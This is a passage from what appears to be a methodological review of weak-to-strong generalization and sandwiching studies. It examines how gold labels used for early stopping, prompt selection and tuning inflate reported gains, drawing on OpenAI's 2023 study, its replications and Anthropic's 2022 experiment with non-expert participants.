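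In the third experiment, Zhu and colleagues ignored the weak labels and trained directly on the same clean examples. That left no clean labels for choosing settings, so they fixed one configuration for each fine-tuning method, trained for 6,000 steps and reported the results from the last step. COSINE did better with fewer than five examples per class. With 10 per class, direct training was ahead on three of the four text classification datasets. To get ahead on the two relation datasets, it needed 10 to 20 per class. On the name-recognition datasets, it needed 50 sentences for CoNLL-03 and 400 for OntoNotes. Those 400 sentences equal 0.3% of the number of weakly labeled examples that COSINE trained on.

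The threshold of 10 slightly favors direct training. Zhu and colleagues tried four ways of fine-tuning, and the best one varied across datasets, so someone without test labels wouldn't have known which to pick.

*Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tabulates accuracies from the 2023 paper for six of the datasets. In the table below, "select" means plain fine-tuning on weak labels, with the clean labels used only for model selection. "Train" means training on the clean labels alone, and "both" means training first on the weak labels and then on the clean ones. All figures are percentages.

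| Dataset | Weak labels themselves | Select, 5 per class | Train, 5 per class | Both, 5 per class | Select, 50 per class | Train, 50 per class | Both, 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 81.2 | 84.0 | 77.0 | 84.1 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 88.2 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 73.3 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 95.0 | 91.0 |
| IMDb (movie reviews) | 73.9 | 79.5 | 70.5 | 79.7 | 81.8 | 88.0 | 86.4 |
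| TREC (question types) | 62.6 | 64.0 | 63.0 | 84.0 | 68.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| ChemProt (chemical relations) | 55.1 | 51.0 | 42.0 | 59.0 | 55.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| SemEval (relations in web text) | 77.3 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 86.2 | 91.0 |

SemEval's validation set is too small for 50 examples per class, so its last three figures use at most 20 per class. On all six datasets, using five labels per class for selection works better than training on them. Training is better on all six with the larger budget, by margins ranging from under 1 point on AGNews to 25 on TREC. Zhang and colleagues reran the comparison with their own code and found the same method ahead in all twelve cases.

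The third experiment is the decisive one because it gives both sides the same clean labels. The first shows that the methods need clean labels, and the second supports the defense that a few clean labels are inexpensive to collect. Only the third shows what those labels could achieve if used directly for training. It is a helper-alone baseline in which the clean labels are the helper. A weak-to-strong study that tuned its prompts on 200 gold labels could run the same check by training the strong model on those 200 labels.

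The weak labels were still useful when clean labels were very scarce. With five clean labels per class, using both kinds beat training on the clean ones alone by 7 to 21 points. With the larger budget of clean labels, the advantage was below 1% on six of the eight datasets. Using both also removed most of the differences between methods, and plain fine-tuning then matched or beat the more sophisticated COSINE and L2R.

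### Prompts chosen without a large labeled set

A similar problem had come up two years earlier in few-shot learning, where a language model sees a few solved examples in its prompt and then answers a new question. Accuracy depends heavily on the prompt's wording, and researchers had been choosing the wording with many more labeled examples than the few they reported. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) measured accuracy when researchers choose the wording using only those few examples.

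They gave nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, five examples each of 41 kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces. For each kind, they chose among about 12 candidate prompts by cross-validation, which predicts each of the five examples from the other four. They also tried a related criterion, minimum description length, which predicts each example from the ones before it.

The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt on average, and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. With GPT-3, the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly improve the results. Across models, the chosen prompt had about a 27% chance of scoring roughly 13% below the average prompt.

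Part of the 5 to 7 points is probably luck. Perez and colleagues scored each prompt on 120 questions and used the same scores to identify the best one, so the selection effect calculated in the previous section could account for several points. But luck in the test scores doesn't explain why cross-validation did only slightly better than choosing at random.

Perez and colleagues also tested ADAPET, a fine-tuning method that led the few-shot rankings on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. They compared 16 combinations of stopping point and one other setting. Choosing the best combination with validation labels gave an average score of 77.2. Choosing by cross-validation on 32 training examples gave 73.0, slightly worse than the 73.9 from choosing at random. This put ADAPET below two older methods, which scored 74.1 and 76.8. The comparison may be unfair, though, because Perez and colleagues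 suspect that the designers of the older methods also used validation examples.

Losing the extra labels hurt few-shot prompting less than it hurt weakly supervised learning. Prompts still worked, but less well. Perez and colleagues concluded that validation examples should count toward the examples a method uses, and that a tuned method should be compared with ordinary training on the same total number of examples.

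### When noisy labels are enough for selection

A later paper, *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner, 2024), found that accuracy on noisy validation labels is often a near-optimal guide to when to stop training. This seems to contradict the first experiment in *Weaker Than You Think*, but the kind of noise may explain the difference. If true-or-false labels are flipped at random, at a rate below one half, a more accurate model also agrees with the noisy labels more often. Rules, and probably weak supervisors too, make systematic mistakes instead. If a rule treats "beautiful" as praise, a model that learns the same rule will score higher on the noisy validation set for mislabeling "beautiful but dull".

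*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) proposes a method that needs no validation set. It tracks how the model's predictions on its own training set change, to find the point where the model moves from fitting correct examples to fitting mislabeled ones. This signal would meet the test for legitimate help, provided nobody tuned it on gold labels from the task under study.

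### Replies in defense of weak labels

Zhang and colleagues replied that the benchmarks in the 2023 study were too easy, because most had few classes and needed no expertise. They built harder tasks and measured how many clean labels it took for training on those labels alone to match the better of two pipelines that also used weak labels. This crossover was below 200 labels on four of six older datasets. It was above 1,000 on Banking77 (bank customers' questions in 77 types) and Amazon31 (product reviews in 31 categories). On a task about unfair clauses in terms of service, training on clean labels alone never matched the better pipeline. With all 200 available labels, it scored 0.35 on a measure that weights all classes equally, while combining clean and weak labels scored 0.58.

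The disagreement with *Weaker Than You Think* is smaller than these totals suggest. A thousand labels spread over 77 classes is about 13 per class, close to the original threshold. The rule writers also had clean labels, 250 for Amazon31 and a similar number for Banking77, which the comparison doesn't count. On Banking77, weak labels plus 250 clean ones scored 75.2%, the same as about 500 clean labels alone, so counting the 250 rule-writing labels removes the advantage at that point. The advantage on the legal task is less affected, because its rules took only 24 labeled examples.

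Zhang and colleagues' result supports the claim that weak labels can be a worthwhile addition to clean ones on tasks that have many classes or require specialized knowledge. It doesn't support the claim that failed in 2023, because they still used clean labels to decide when to stop the weakly supervised training.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, counted labels more strictly, using tasks from OpenAI's weak-to-strong study. They charged $1 in an invented currency for a gold label and $0.10 for a label from a small model, and included validation labels in the budget. They used weak validation labels to decide when to stop training on weak labels. With a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student, buying only weak labels was best for budgets up to $64, a mixture was best around $256 to $512, and buying only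 gold labels was best from $1,024. Mallen and Belrose chose the best mixture for each budget by test accuracy, which slightly overstates how well the mixtures perform. They also left the 8,000 gold labels that trained the supervisor out of the budget, which is defensible if the supervisor stands in for a person with existing skills.

### Whether to select or train with a small gold budget

Studies from 2026 suggest that the answer depends on the quality of the training labels and on what "selection" includes. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) fine-tuned language models on ordinary, not deliberately weak, training data and measured how much validation labels help in choosing which saved version to keep. On mathematics, choosing by accuracy on about 300 validation examples beat keeping the last version by 0.01 points, with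 a confidence interval from −0.33 to +0.35. On commonsense questions, choosing with 1,024 validation questions gained 0.09 points, again with an interval that included zero. With training data like this, the labels would probably do more good in the training set, although Chang and colleagues didn't test this.

Selection can matter much more when a method has many settings and few examples. *LAMP* (2026) adapts image-recognition models using four labeled images per class. On satellite images, increasing the validation set from one image per class to four improved accuracy by 3.3 or 4.9 points, depending on the model. The larger validation set brings the total to eight labeled images per class, so a fair comparison is with a method that trains on all eight.

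Gold labels can also help to clean or extend a noisy dataset. *CAVA* (Mai, Lin and Nguyen, 2026) used 2,000 clean labels to find errors among 50,000 noisy labels, each meant to name a category that an image does not belong to. The resulting classifier reached 91.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, while one trained from scratch on the 2,000 clean labels reached 71.5%. But the paper discloses that the network supplying the image features for finding errors was trained on 50,000 clean labels. When Mai and colleagues replaced it with a network trained on only the 2,000 images, accuracy fell to 75.2%, reducing the advantage from 20 points to less than 4.

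*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes a more efficient use of gold labels. A small classifier learned from 500 of them which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and then labeled a much larger set for training. Direct training needed between 1,000 and 2,500 gold labels to perform as well. The method explicitly uses its gold labels to train the labeler, so a fair comparison has to count all 500.

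### What carries over to large pretrained models

The accounting rule carries over unchanged. Gold labels that guide selection count towards the budget, and the baseline to beat is the strong model trained on those same labels. The mechanism behind early stopping probably carries over too. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa with different amounts of pretraining, all trained on weak labels. The version pretrained on 1 million words fitted the weak labels faster than the correct ones and struggled to beat the rules that produced those labels at any stage. The version pretrained on 100 billion words was better at predicting the correct labels early on, then drifted towards the weak ones. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves, for a simplified network with abundant data, that a strong model can generalize beyond its weak supervisor if training stops early enough, but this doesn't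 show how to find the stopping point without correct labels.

The complete failure in the first experiment may not carry over, because RoBERTa-base is tiny by current standards and keyword rules are cruder than a trained model's judgments. OpenAI's students usually beat their supervisors even without gold-label stopping. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) found that machine-made labels can work without any human labels from the target dataset. Labels from an 8-billion-parameter language model raised a small detector's score on unfamiliar datasets from 0.672 to 0.861, where the score measures how often the detector ranks a hateful post above a harmless one. But the student was the weaker of the two models, and it did not surpass the labeling model, which scored 0.874.

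Larger models also learn more from each gold label, which makes the same-budget baseline harder to beat. Mallen and Belrose found that GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on their version of MMLU, a broad exam-style test, with just 10 gold examples, although earlier training by OpenAI may have made that test unusually easy for it. Ten gold labels would barely help RoBERTa, but they may help a model like GPT-4o-mini more than thousands of weak labels would.

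## OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong generalization study

Most weak-to-strong experiments on language models follow the design that Burns and colleagues on OpenAI's Superalignment team published in 2023. They were unusually open about where they used gold labels, so readers can check each kind of outside help separately.

The study's scores are out of date, since its largest student, GPT-4, was OpenAI's best model in 2023 and is now several generations behind current models. The researchers' use of gold labels still matters because later studies copied the procedure.

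### The design and the headline results

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models that shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but differed in size. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor in their paper is a small member of this series, not GPT-2 itself.

OpenAI split the gold-labeled examples in each language dataset in half. The supervisor trained on the gold labels in one half, then labeled the other half for the student. Questions about the same passage always went into the same half, so the supervisor never labeled a near-copy of something it had trained on. OpenAI converted every dataset to yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%. The weak labels were probabilities, so the student also received the supervisor's confidence in each answer.

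In chess, the supervisor and the student each trained on 50,000 puzzles, with another 5,000 used for testing. The model read the moves that led to a position and had to write the best next move. The third task was reward modeling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Developers use these predictions to train the chatbot. The data came from proprietary datasets used for ChatGPT, so outsiders can't rerun this task.

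| Task | PGR from plain fine-tuning on weak labels | PGR with the best method for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Language (median, smallest supervisor and largest student) | About 25% | Nearly 80%, with the confidence loss |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% at best for small gaps | Higher with intermediate models, especially for large students |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 points higher, with generative fine-tuning |

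Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, though often only slightly. As students got larger, PGR (the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers) rose on the language tasks but fell in chess.

The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for plain fine-tuning, with GPT-4 typically recovering about half the gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor. The median of about 25% is the better baseline for the 80% figure because both describe the smallest supervisor with the largest student.

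### How the confidence loss works

A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. In ordinary fine-tuning it is the cross-entropy (CE), which shrinks as the student's probabilities approach the labels. A student that minimizes it perfectly on weak labels copies the supervisor, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues therefore added a second term that rewards the student for standing by its own answer:

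loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1)

This is the same as training on a blend of the two labels. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student gives it 90%. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, and the student's label counted as 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps most of its confidence. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.65, which still favors the student's answer.

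The researchers set α to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They raised it gradually from 0 over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor had the most influence while the student was still learning what the task was. The method helps only if the student is mostly right when it confidently disagrees with its supervisor, which is more plausible for a large pretrained model than for a small one. The results fit this explanation, since the loss made smaller students slightly worse and helped most when the gap between supervisor and student was wide.

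There is also direct evidence that the confidence loss reduced copying. After plain fine-tuning, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have learned some of the mistakes. The confidence loss lowered this agreement, mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on.

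The loss uses one piece of information from the answer key. Burns and colleagues rounded the student's answers using a cutoff that counted exactly half of each batch as "yes", which is the right share because they had balanced the datasets using the gold labels. Without an answer key, someone would have to estimate the share from the supervisor's predictions, as Burns and colleagues recommend for unbalanced data. They found that this balancing had a small or neutral effect for most datasets and model pairs but a significant benefit in a few settings. It probably accounts for little of the median, but it does help, and a replication on unbalanced data should not use it.

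### Stopping training with gold labels

As in weakly supervised learning, a student's true accuracy can peak early in training and then fall. When the student is much stronger than its supervisor, the fall can begin before the student has seen all its training data once. Burns and colleagues describe using gold labels to stop at the peak as cheating, and they measured how much it would help.

On the language tasks, stopping at the gold-label peak gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was best. The weak-label rule, which is the legitimate one, therefore gained roughly 5 of the 15 points. In reward modeling, gold-label stopping raised PGR by about 5 points over training to the end. Burns and colleagues note that these peaks may be slightly too high, since the best of many noisy scores is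 partly luck.

The main language results don't include help from gold labels, because the researchers used weak labels to decide when to stop training. This is hard to reconcile with a passage in the paper that describes students trained without any early stopping, but neither account involves gold labels. The researchers trained the chess and reward models for a fixed number of passes through the data.

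The confidence loss also made the cheating less useful, because a student that copies fewer mistakes gains less from stopping at the right moment. For the widest gaps, gold-label stopping beat weak-label stopping by about 15 points with plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

For one reward-modeling result, Burns and colleagues used gold labels to decide when to stop training. Combined with generative fine-tuning, this gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 30–40%, comparable to their language and chess results. They present it as an illustration of what ideal stopping could achieve. If stopping this way added its usual 5 points, the PGR without it would be about 25–35%.

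A few side experiments also involve outside help and are easy to mistake for weak supervision:

- In one, the researchers fine-tuned students on weak labels, froze them, and trained a simple classifier on their internal activations using gold labels. Average accuracy was 78%, compared with 72% for the same classifier on a model without the weak fine-tuning and 82% for full fine-tuning on gold labels. This indicates that weak labels made the right concept easier to find inside the model, but someone still needed gold labels to find it.
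- In another, GPT-4 ranked questions by difficulty, and students then trained on gold labels for the easiest 30% or 50%. Here a strong model chose the training set.

Neither experiment contributes to the headline results.

### Tuning and the search for a method

The researchers repeatedly checked their methods against gold labels, so the published methods were selected with the help of those labels. An appendix covers ten other families of methods, including filtering out uncertain weak labels, stronger regularization, rephrasing the questions and averaging model weights. Most gave little or no improvement, although Burns and colleagues say they didn't tune each one thoroughly.

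Luck in this search can't explain the confidence loss's gain of about 55 points in median PGR. If eleven equally good methods, each with a true accuracy of 75%, were scored on 500 questions, the best would appear about 3 points more accurate than it is. With a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, that would add about 15 points of PGR on a single dataset. Across 22 datasets, most of that luck would cancel out, leaving roughly 4 points on the median.

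Gold labels may also have helped the researchers find a method that is actually better. They guarded against this well by holding out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks, and by tuning settings only on smaller models and 8 of the 22 datasets. The final runs therefore tested whether a method developed on some tasks and smaller students would carry over to other tasks and a larger student. Their procedure is close to tuning only on other tasks, which people supervising a superhuman model could also do.

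The safeguard has two weaknesses. The held-out tasks were no harder in kind than the tuning tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that settings carry over from easy questions to hard ones. The headline median also covers all 22 datasets, including the 8 used for tuning, so a separate median for the other 14 would be cleaner. The researchers couldn't have tuned the higher α for the largest students on GPT-4 without breaking their own rule, so presumably they extrapolated it from the smaller models.

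### Learning from replies that stronger models may have written

Generative fine-tuning was the best method for reward modeling. Before the student saw any weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies in the dataset, ignoring which reply people had preferred. They wanted to make the difference between good and bad replies more prominent inside the model. The training text included both good and bad replies, so it didn't reveal the preference labels.

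People or stronger models could have written some of the replies, so a student trained to predict them may learn what a very good answer looks like, even if nobody marks it as good. Burns and colleagues compare this to pretraining leakage. They suggest collecting replies only from weaker models, but leave this for later work.

Generative fine-tuning also improves a model that is later trained on gold labels, so comparing the improved student with the original ceiling would have inflated performance gap recovered (PGR). The researchers therefore gave the ceiling model the same extra training, and PGR still rose by 10 to 20 points. It also rose when the supervisor got the extra training too, so unequal treatment probably doesn't explain the gain. But because every arm used the same replies, these comparisons can't separate the benefit of practicing on relevant text from the benefit of training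 on text by a stronger author.

### Intermediate models in chess

Student models trained on chess did badly under much weaker supervisors, so Burns and colleagues used bootstrapping, a chain of models in which each supervises the next, with two intermediate sizes between the original supervisor and the final student. Accuracy leveled off as the student grew under plain fine-tuning but kept rising when the two intermediate models were added.

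The researchers disclosed the intermediate models, and none of these models saw gold labels for the puzzles, so they are not hidden helpers. Each step used 50,000 new puzzles, so the whole chain used three times as many unlabeled puzzles as plain fine-tuning. This imbalance is unlikely to matter much, because the final student still trained on 50,000.

The strong model's performance without any supervisor poses a more serious challenge. Its pretraining data included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher, a good club standard, so it could suggest moves without further training. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. These supervisors can't be credited with drawing out the model's chess ability, because training on their labels made it play worse. PGR doesn't reveal this problem because it compares the student only with the supervisor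 and the ceiling.

In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped much less in the other settings. It brought small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modeling, where plain fine-tuning didn't get worse as the gap between supervisor and student widened.

### Pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues list pretraining leakage as one of two main differences between their experiments and supervising a superhuman model. Their models' pretraining data may have included the language tasks in slightly different wording, for instance as questions on online forums. A superhuman model might instead have learned its abilities through reinforcement learning or as a by-product of predicting other things. If abilities learned that way are harder to elicit, the study's results are too optimistic.

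Leakage can also affect the gap in ability between the supervisor and the student. Both had the same pretraining data, but larger models probably retained more of it. A wide gap on a science quiz may therefore be partly due to differences in how much of the relevant text each model retained.

A prompting experiment supports this concern. On seven of the language tasks, the largest models did well when simply asked the question, and putting five gold-labeled examples in the prompt was competitive with full fine-tuning on many of the tasks. When the five examples had weak labels instead, the largest students matched or beat students given plain fine-tuning on weak labels. The models needed little supervision because they already had the ability and it was easy to elicit. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, but they had not tested this.

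The researchers partly addressed this problem by repeating the experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two stronger networks trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels, so neither could have memorized the answers. AlexNet labeled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, and the researchers used those labels to train a simple classifier on top of each frozen network. They tested the classifiers on another 10,000 photographs.

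| Student network | AlexNet alone | Student with AlexNet's labels | Same network with gold labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

This is good evidence that a student can surpass its supervisor without having seen the answers. It is weaker evidence about how much leakage contributed to the language results, which involve different models and a different kind of task. Tuning is also a small concern, because the ResNet50 classifier trained for 20 passes through the data and the ViT-B/8 classifier for 5, and Burns and colleagues don't say how they chose these numbers. The length of training can make a large difference when labels are noisy.

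The other main difference is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had no particular practice at imitating small models. To test what would happen if imitation were easy, the researchers added a sentence to each question stating the supervisor's opinion. PGR fell to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The headline numbers therefore depend on the supervisor's errors being hard for the student to learn, although that difficulty isn't a form of outside help.

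### Replications

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the language experiments with public models. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was Llama 3 with 8 billion. EleutherAI used held-out weak predictions to decide when to stop training each student and kept a separate gold-labeled set for the final scores, so its design avoids the stopping problem.

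EleutherAI used Burns and colleagues' datasets plus a few others, for a total of 25. Every model was nearly perfect on four of the datasets, which left no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21. The basic finding therefore holds with different models and without gold-label stopping.

The evidence for the confidence loss was weaker. It beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but statistical tests of the average and typical improvement gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. The number of wins alone is fairly convincing, since 16 or more would occur about 1% of the time if both methods were equally likely to win on each dataset. The two statistical tests also account for the size of each difference, so when the confidence loss did worse, the gap was probably larger than in its usual win.

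This is consistent with the jump from 25% to nearly 80%, because EleutherAI's models were much closer in ability. EleutherAI roughly estimates that compute grows with the square of model size, which would give the student about 256 times the supervisor's compute. Burns and colleagues also found that the loss helped little at gaps of that size.

EleutherAI tried other methods, including having the student relabel its own training data and removing labels that conflicted with a simple classifier's predictions, but none helped consistently. EleutherAI concluded that people would need a source of truth more reliable than ordinary human supervision to check whether a model had generalized as they hoped. This requirement is sensible, but it brings gold labels back into a procedure that is supposed to work without them.

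Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, used the same pair of models on 19 datasets to study what kind of data produces the gain. They attribute it to examples that contain both an easy clue, which the supervisor can use, and a harder one, which only the student can learn. The supervisor labels these examples correctly because of the easy clue, and the student learns the harder clue from them. The student can then answer questions that contain only the harder clue. Students generally improved as the researchers raised the proportion of such examples. With too few, a student could end up worse than its supervisor. Other datasets therefore won't necessarily show the gain that EleutherAI found on every dataset it tested.

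Later results are similarly uneven. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained Qwen-14B on weak labels from two smaller models. They used the default settings in OpenAI's published code, which leaves less room for tuning on gold labels. They tested science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and questions about everyday situations (CosmosQA). The table gives PGR in percent.

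| Supervisor and method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, plain fine-tuning | 46 | 4 | 21 |
| GPT-2, confidence loss | 61 | −11 | 27 |
| Qwen-1.8B, plain fine-tuning | 45 | 18 | 21 |
| Qwen-1.8B, confidence loss | 59 | 33 | 21 |

With plain fine-tuning, the student beat its supervisor in all six cases. The confidence loss helped on SciQ both times, but with GPT-2 as the supervisor it pushed the BoolQ student below its supervisor. None of these results approaches 80%, although three datasets are too few to estimate the median over 22.

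Lang and colleagues did better with their own method, which predicts whether the strong model already knows an answer and, if so, replaces the weak label with that answer. The predictor learns from gold labels on another dataset. This is outside help, but it is more defensible than tuning on the task itself. The method also worked on SciQ when the gold labels came from CosmosQA, so the benefit didn't depend on gold labels from closely related science questions.

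Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) reran the image experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. With AlexNet supervising DINO ViT-B/8, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 66.8% under a ceiling of 74.5%, a PGR of about 61%, compared with 41.5% in the original study. They chose training settings by the loss on a validation set. If that set had gold labels, some of the improvement could come from them, so the rerun is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

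The same study also tested what happens when the supervisor lacks gold-labeled training data of the same kind as the student's, which the usual design provides. Jeon and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on clean photographs and had it label distorted ones, with blur, noise or fog, for example. The DINO ResNet50 student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of distortion. Distortion also made AlexNet far less accurate, sometimes below 10%, so it is hard to separate the effect of unfamiliar data from that of a weak supervisor. Still, a person judging superhuman work would be in a similar position, with experience only of easier material.

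The confidence loss raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs to 68.3%, but bootstrapping lowered it to 65.7%. On Amazon reviews, where the gaps between weak and strong models were under 2 points, both methods did worse than plain fine-tuning for the two pairs of language models that Jeon and colleagues tested. PGR is very unstable when the gaps are this small, but the results don't show that either method reliably improves on plain fine-tuning.

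Results in mathematics vary even more. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found PGRs between 7% and 66% from plain fine-tuning. Their own method keeps only answers that the supervisor gives consistently, then has the improved student answer the discarded questions. It reached PGRs of 90% to 127%. The researchers appear to have picked the consistency thresholds by benchmark score, since they report the best results and describe no separate validation set.

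The effect of that choice can be estimated for one pair of models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the final Llama 3 student scored between 80.7% and 81.5%, depending on which of four thresholds the first stage used. PGR is measured against a gap of only about 5.6 points here, so picking the best threshold instead of the worst added about 14 points of PGR. That is small next to the reported rise from 7% to 121%, so the help inflated the result but doesn't explain most of the improvement, at least for this pair.

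In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), by contrast, GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to learn any mathematical reasoning from weak models. The paper also proves, within its theoretical framework, that a model trained on weak labels generally doesn't converge on the correct answers. This is compatible with the positive results, because a student can outperform its supervisor and still make persistent errors.

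By 2026, some methods called weak-to-strong had moved further from the original design. *CritICL* (2026) uses a collection of small models' mistakes to improve a strong model's reasoning when it answers. GPT-4o-mini sorted these mistakes into types. The researchers compared 300 of its annotations with those of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 100 with people's, and found substantial agreement. This establishes that the annotations are good, but it also increases the concern about outside help, because a reliable annotator may be supplying what the small models lack. Settling the question would require having one of the small models sort the mistakes instead.

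### Verdicts for language, chess and reward modeling

In the language experiments, students outperform their supervisors even without gold-label stopping. The original runs didn't use it, and EleutherAI got the same result on every dataset that had a gap to recover. Nobody has tested whether language-model students would still outperform their supervisors without pretraining leakage. The image experiment makes this more plausible, but nobody has shown how much of the language PGR would remain.

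The reported size of the rise to nearly 80% with the confidence loss has not been tested. The study held GPT-4 out of tuning, so tuning is unlikely to have produced most of the gain, but the published median includes the datasets used for tuning. EleutherAI could not check the size of the gain because its models were too close in ability. Lang and colleagues got mixed results, which is a reason not to expect the same rise from other models.

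In the chess experiments, the improvement from bootstrapping still holds, because the intermediate models are legitimate and the researchers did not use ground-truth labels to decide when to stop training. The broader claim that weak labels elicit the strong model's chess ability fails wherever the student did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. For the remaining weak-strong pairs, the fair measure would be how much the student outperforms the model without fine-tuning.

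In reward modeling, the modest PGR of about 10% from plain fine-tuning still stands, because none of the disclosed uses of gold labels contributed to it. Outsiders can't repeat it on OpenAI's data, but Jeon and colleagues found a PGR of 23% on public data about harmless replies, using GPT-4o only to score the finished students. The extra 10 to 20 points from generative fine-tuning are untested, because no one has run the necessary control, which would use only replies from weaker models. The combined figure of 30–40% can't count as a result of weak supervision while it includes stopping based on gold labels.

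## The 2022 sandwiching study of non-experts with a chat assistant

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran a sandwiching experiment with real people, a year before OpenAI used small models as stand-ins for human supervisors. Participants answered hard multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant that often made mistakes. They did better with the assistant than either they or the assistant did alone.

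The strong model is a declared helper in this study, so it is not a hidden confound. We still need to check whether other help came with it, and whether the participants supervised the assistant or only pooled their knowledge with it.

### What the participants did

Bowman and colleagues hired two groups of five people through Surge AI, a data-labeling company. One group worked on MMLU, whose questions come mostly from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other worked on QuALITY, a set of questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words. Reading one text takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question, so they needed the assistant to find the relevant passages.

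The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model. Participants could ask it anything and restart the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer. Each participant answered 100 randomly chosen questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without it.

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
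| Assistant, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Assistant, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the assistant, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the assistant, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The weighted vote combines the answers of four people and gives confident answers more weight. For the best prompting method, the assistant reasoned step by step 20 times, and a model trained on human preferences picked the best attempt. On MMLU, the prompt also included five questions with their correct answers.

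People with the assistant beat the assistant's own best score by about 10 points on both tasks. The largest gain over unaided people was 36 points, between the aided and unaided votes on QuALITY. For individuals, the average gain was 28 points on QuALITY and 18 on MMLU.

The assistant's scores come from the full validation sets, so the people and the assistant didn't answer exactly the same questions. With 100 questions and four people, the standard error of the assisted average is about 2 points if the four make independent mistakes and about 4 if they all miss the same questions. A lucky draw of questions is therefore unlikely to explain a 10-point lead. Four people per task are too few to show how well others would do.

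### What came in besides the assistant

Anthropic had already trained the assistant on human feedback to be helpful. Bowman and colleagues say this training lets people draw out a surprisingly rich range of knowledge through conversation. The test for legitimate help allows the supervisor to use the strong model freely, but a model that already tries to help is easier to supervise than one that doesn't. Multiple-choice questions are also fairly common on the web, so to some extent the assistant had already received supervised training on this kind of task.

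After each answer, the interface showed participants the correct one so that they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. In effect, this tuned the participants' habits on gold labels. Bowman and colleagues call it a compromise with no counterpart in real oversight. The feedback probably added little once people had started, because average accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work, though that comparison could miss anything people learned from the first few questions.

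The instructions also helped participants. Bowman and colleagues told the QuALITY group that the assistant would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right if simply asked to answer them, which nobody could know without an answer key. They also passed on advice from earlier participants, such as asking very precise questions.

Surge AI screened, trained and paid the participants. The paper doesn't report how the company screened them, what the training covered, or how much practice they had before the scored questions. They earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for accuracy. Bowman and colleagues banned web search when participants worked alone, but don't say whether the ban applied when participants had the assistant.

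Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each group of five for doing too well alone. The person excluded from the MMLU group scored 84%, while the other four averaged 57%, and the person excluded from the QuALITY group scored 89%, while the rest averaged 49%. Both beat the assistant's best score, so they weren't weak supervisors. The researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating but thought the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading.

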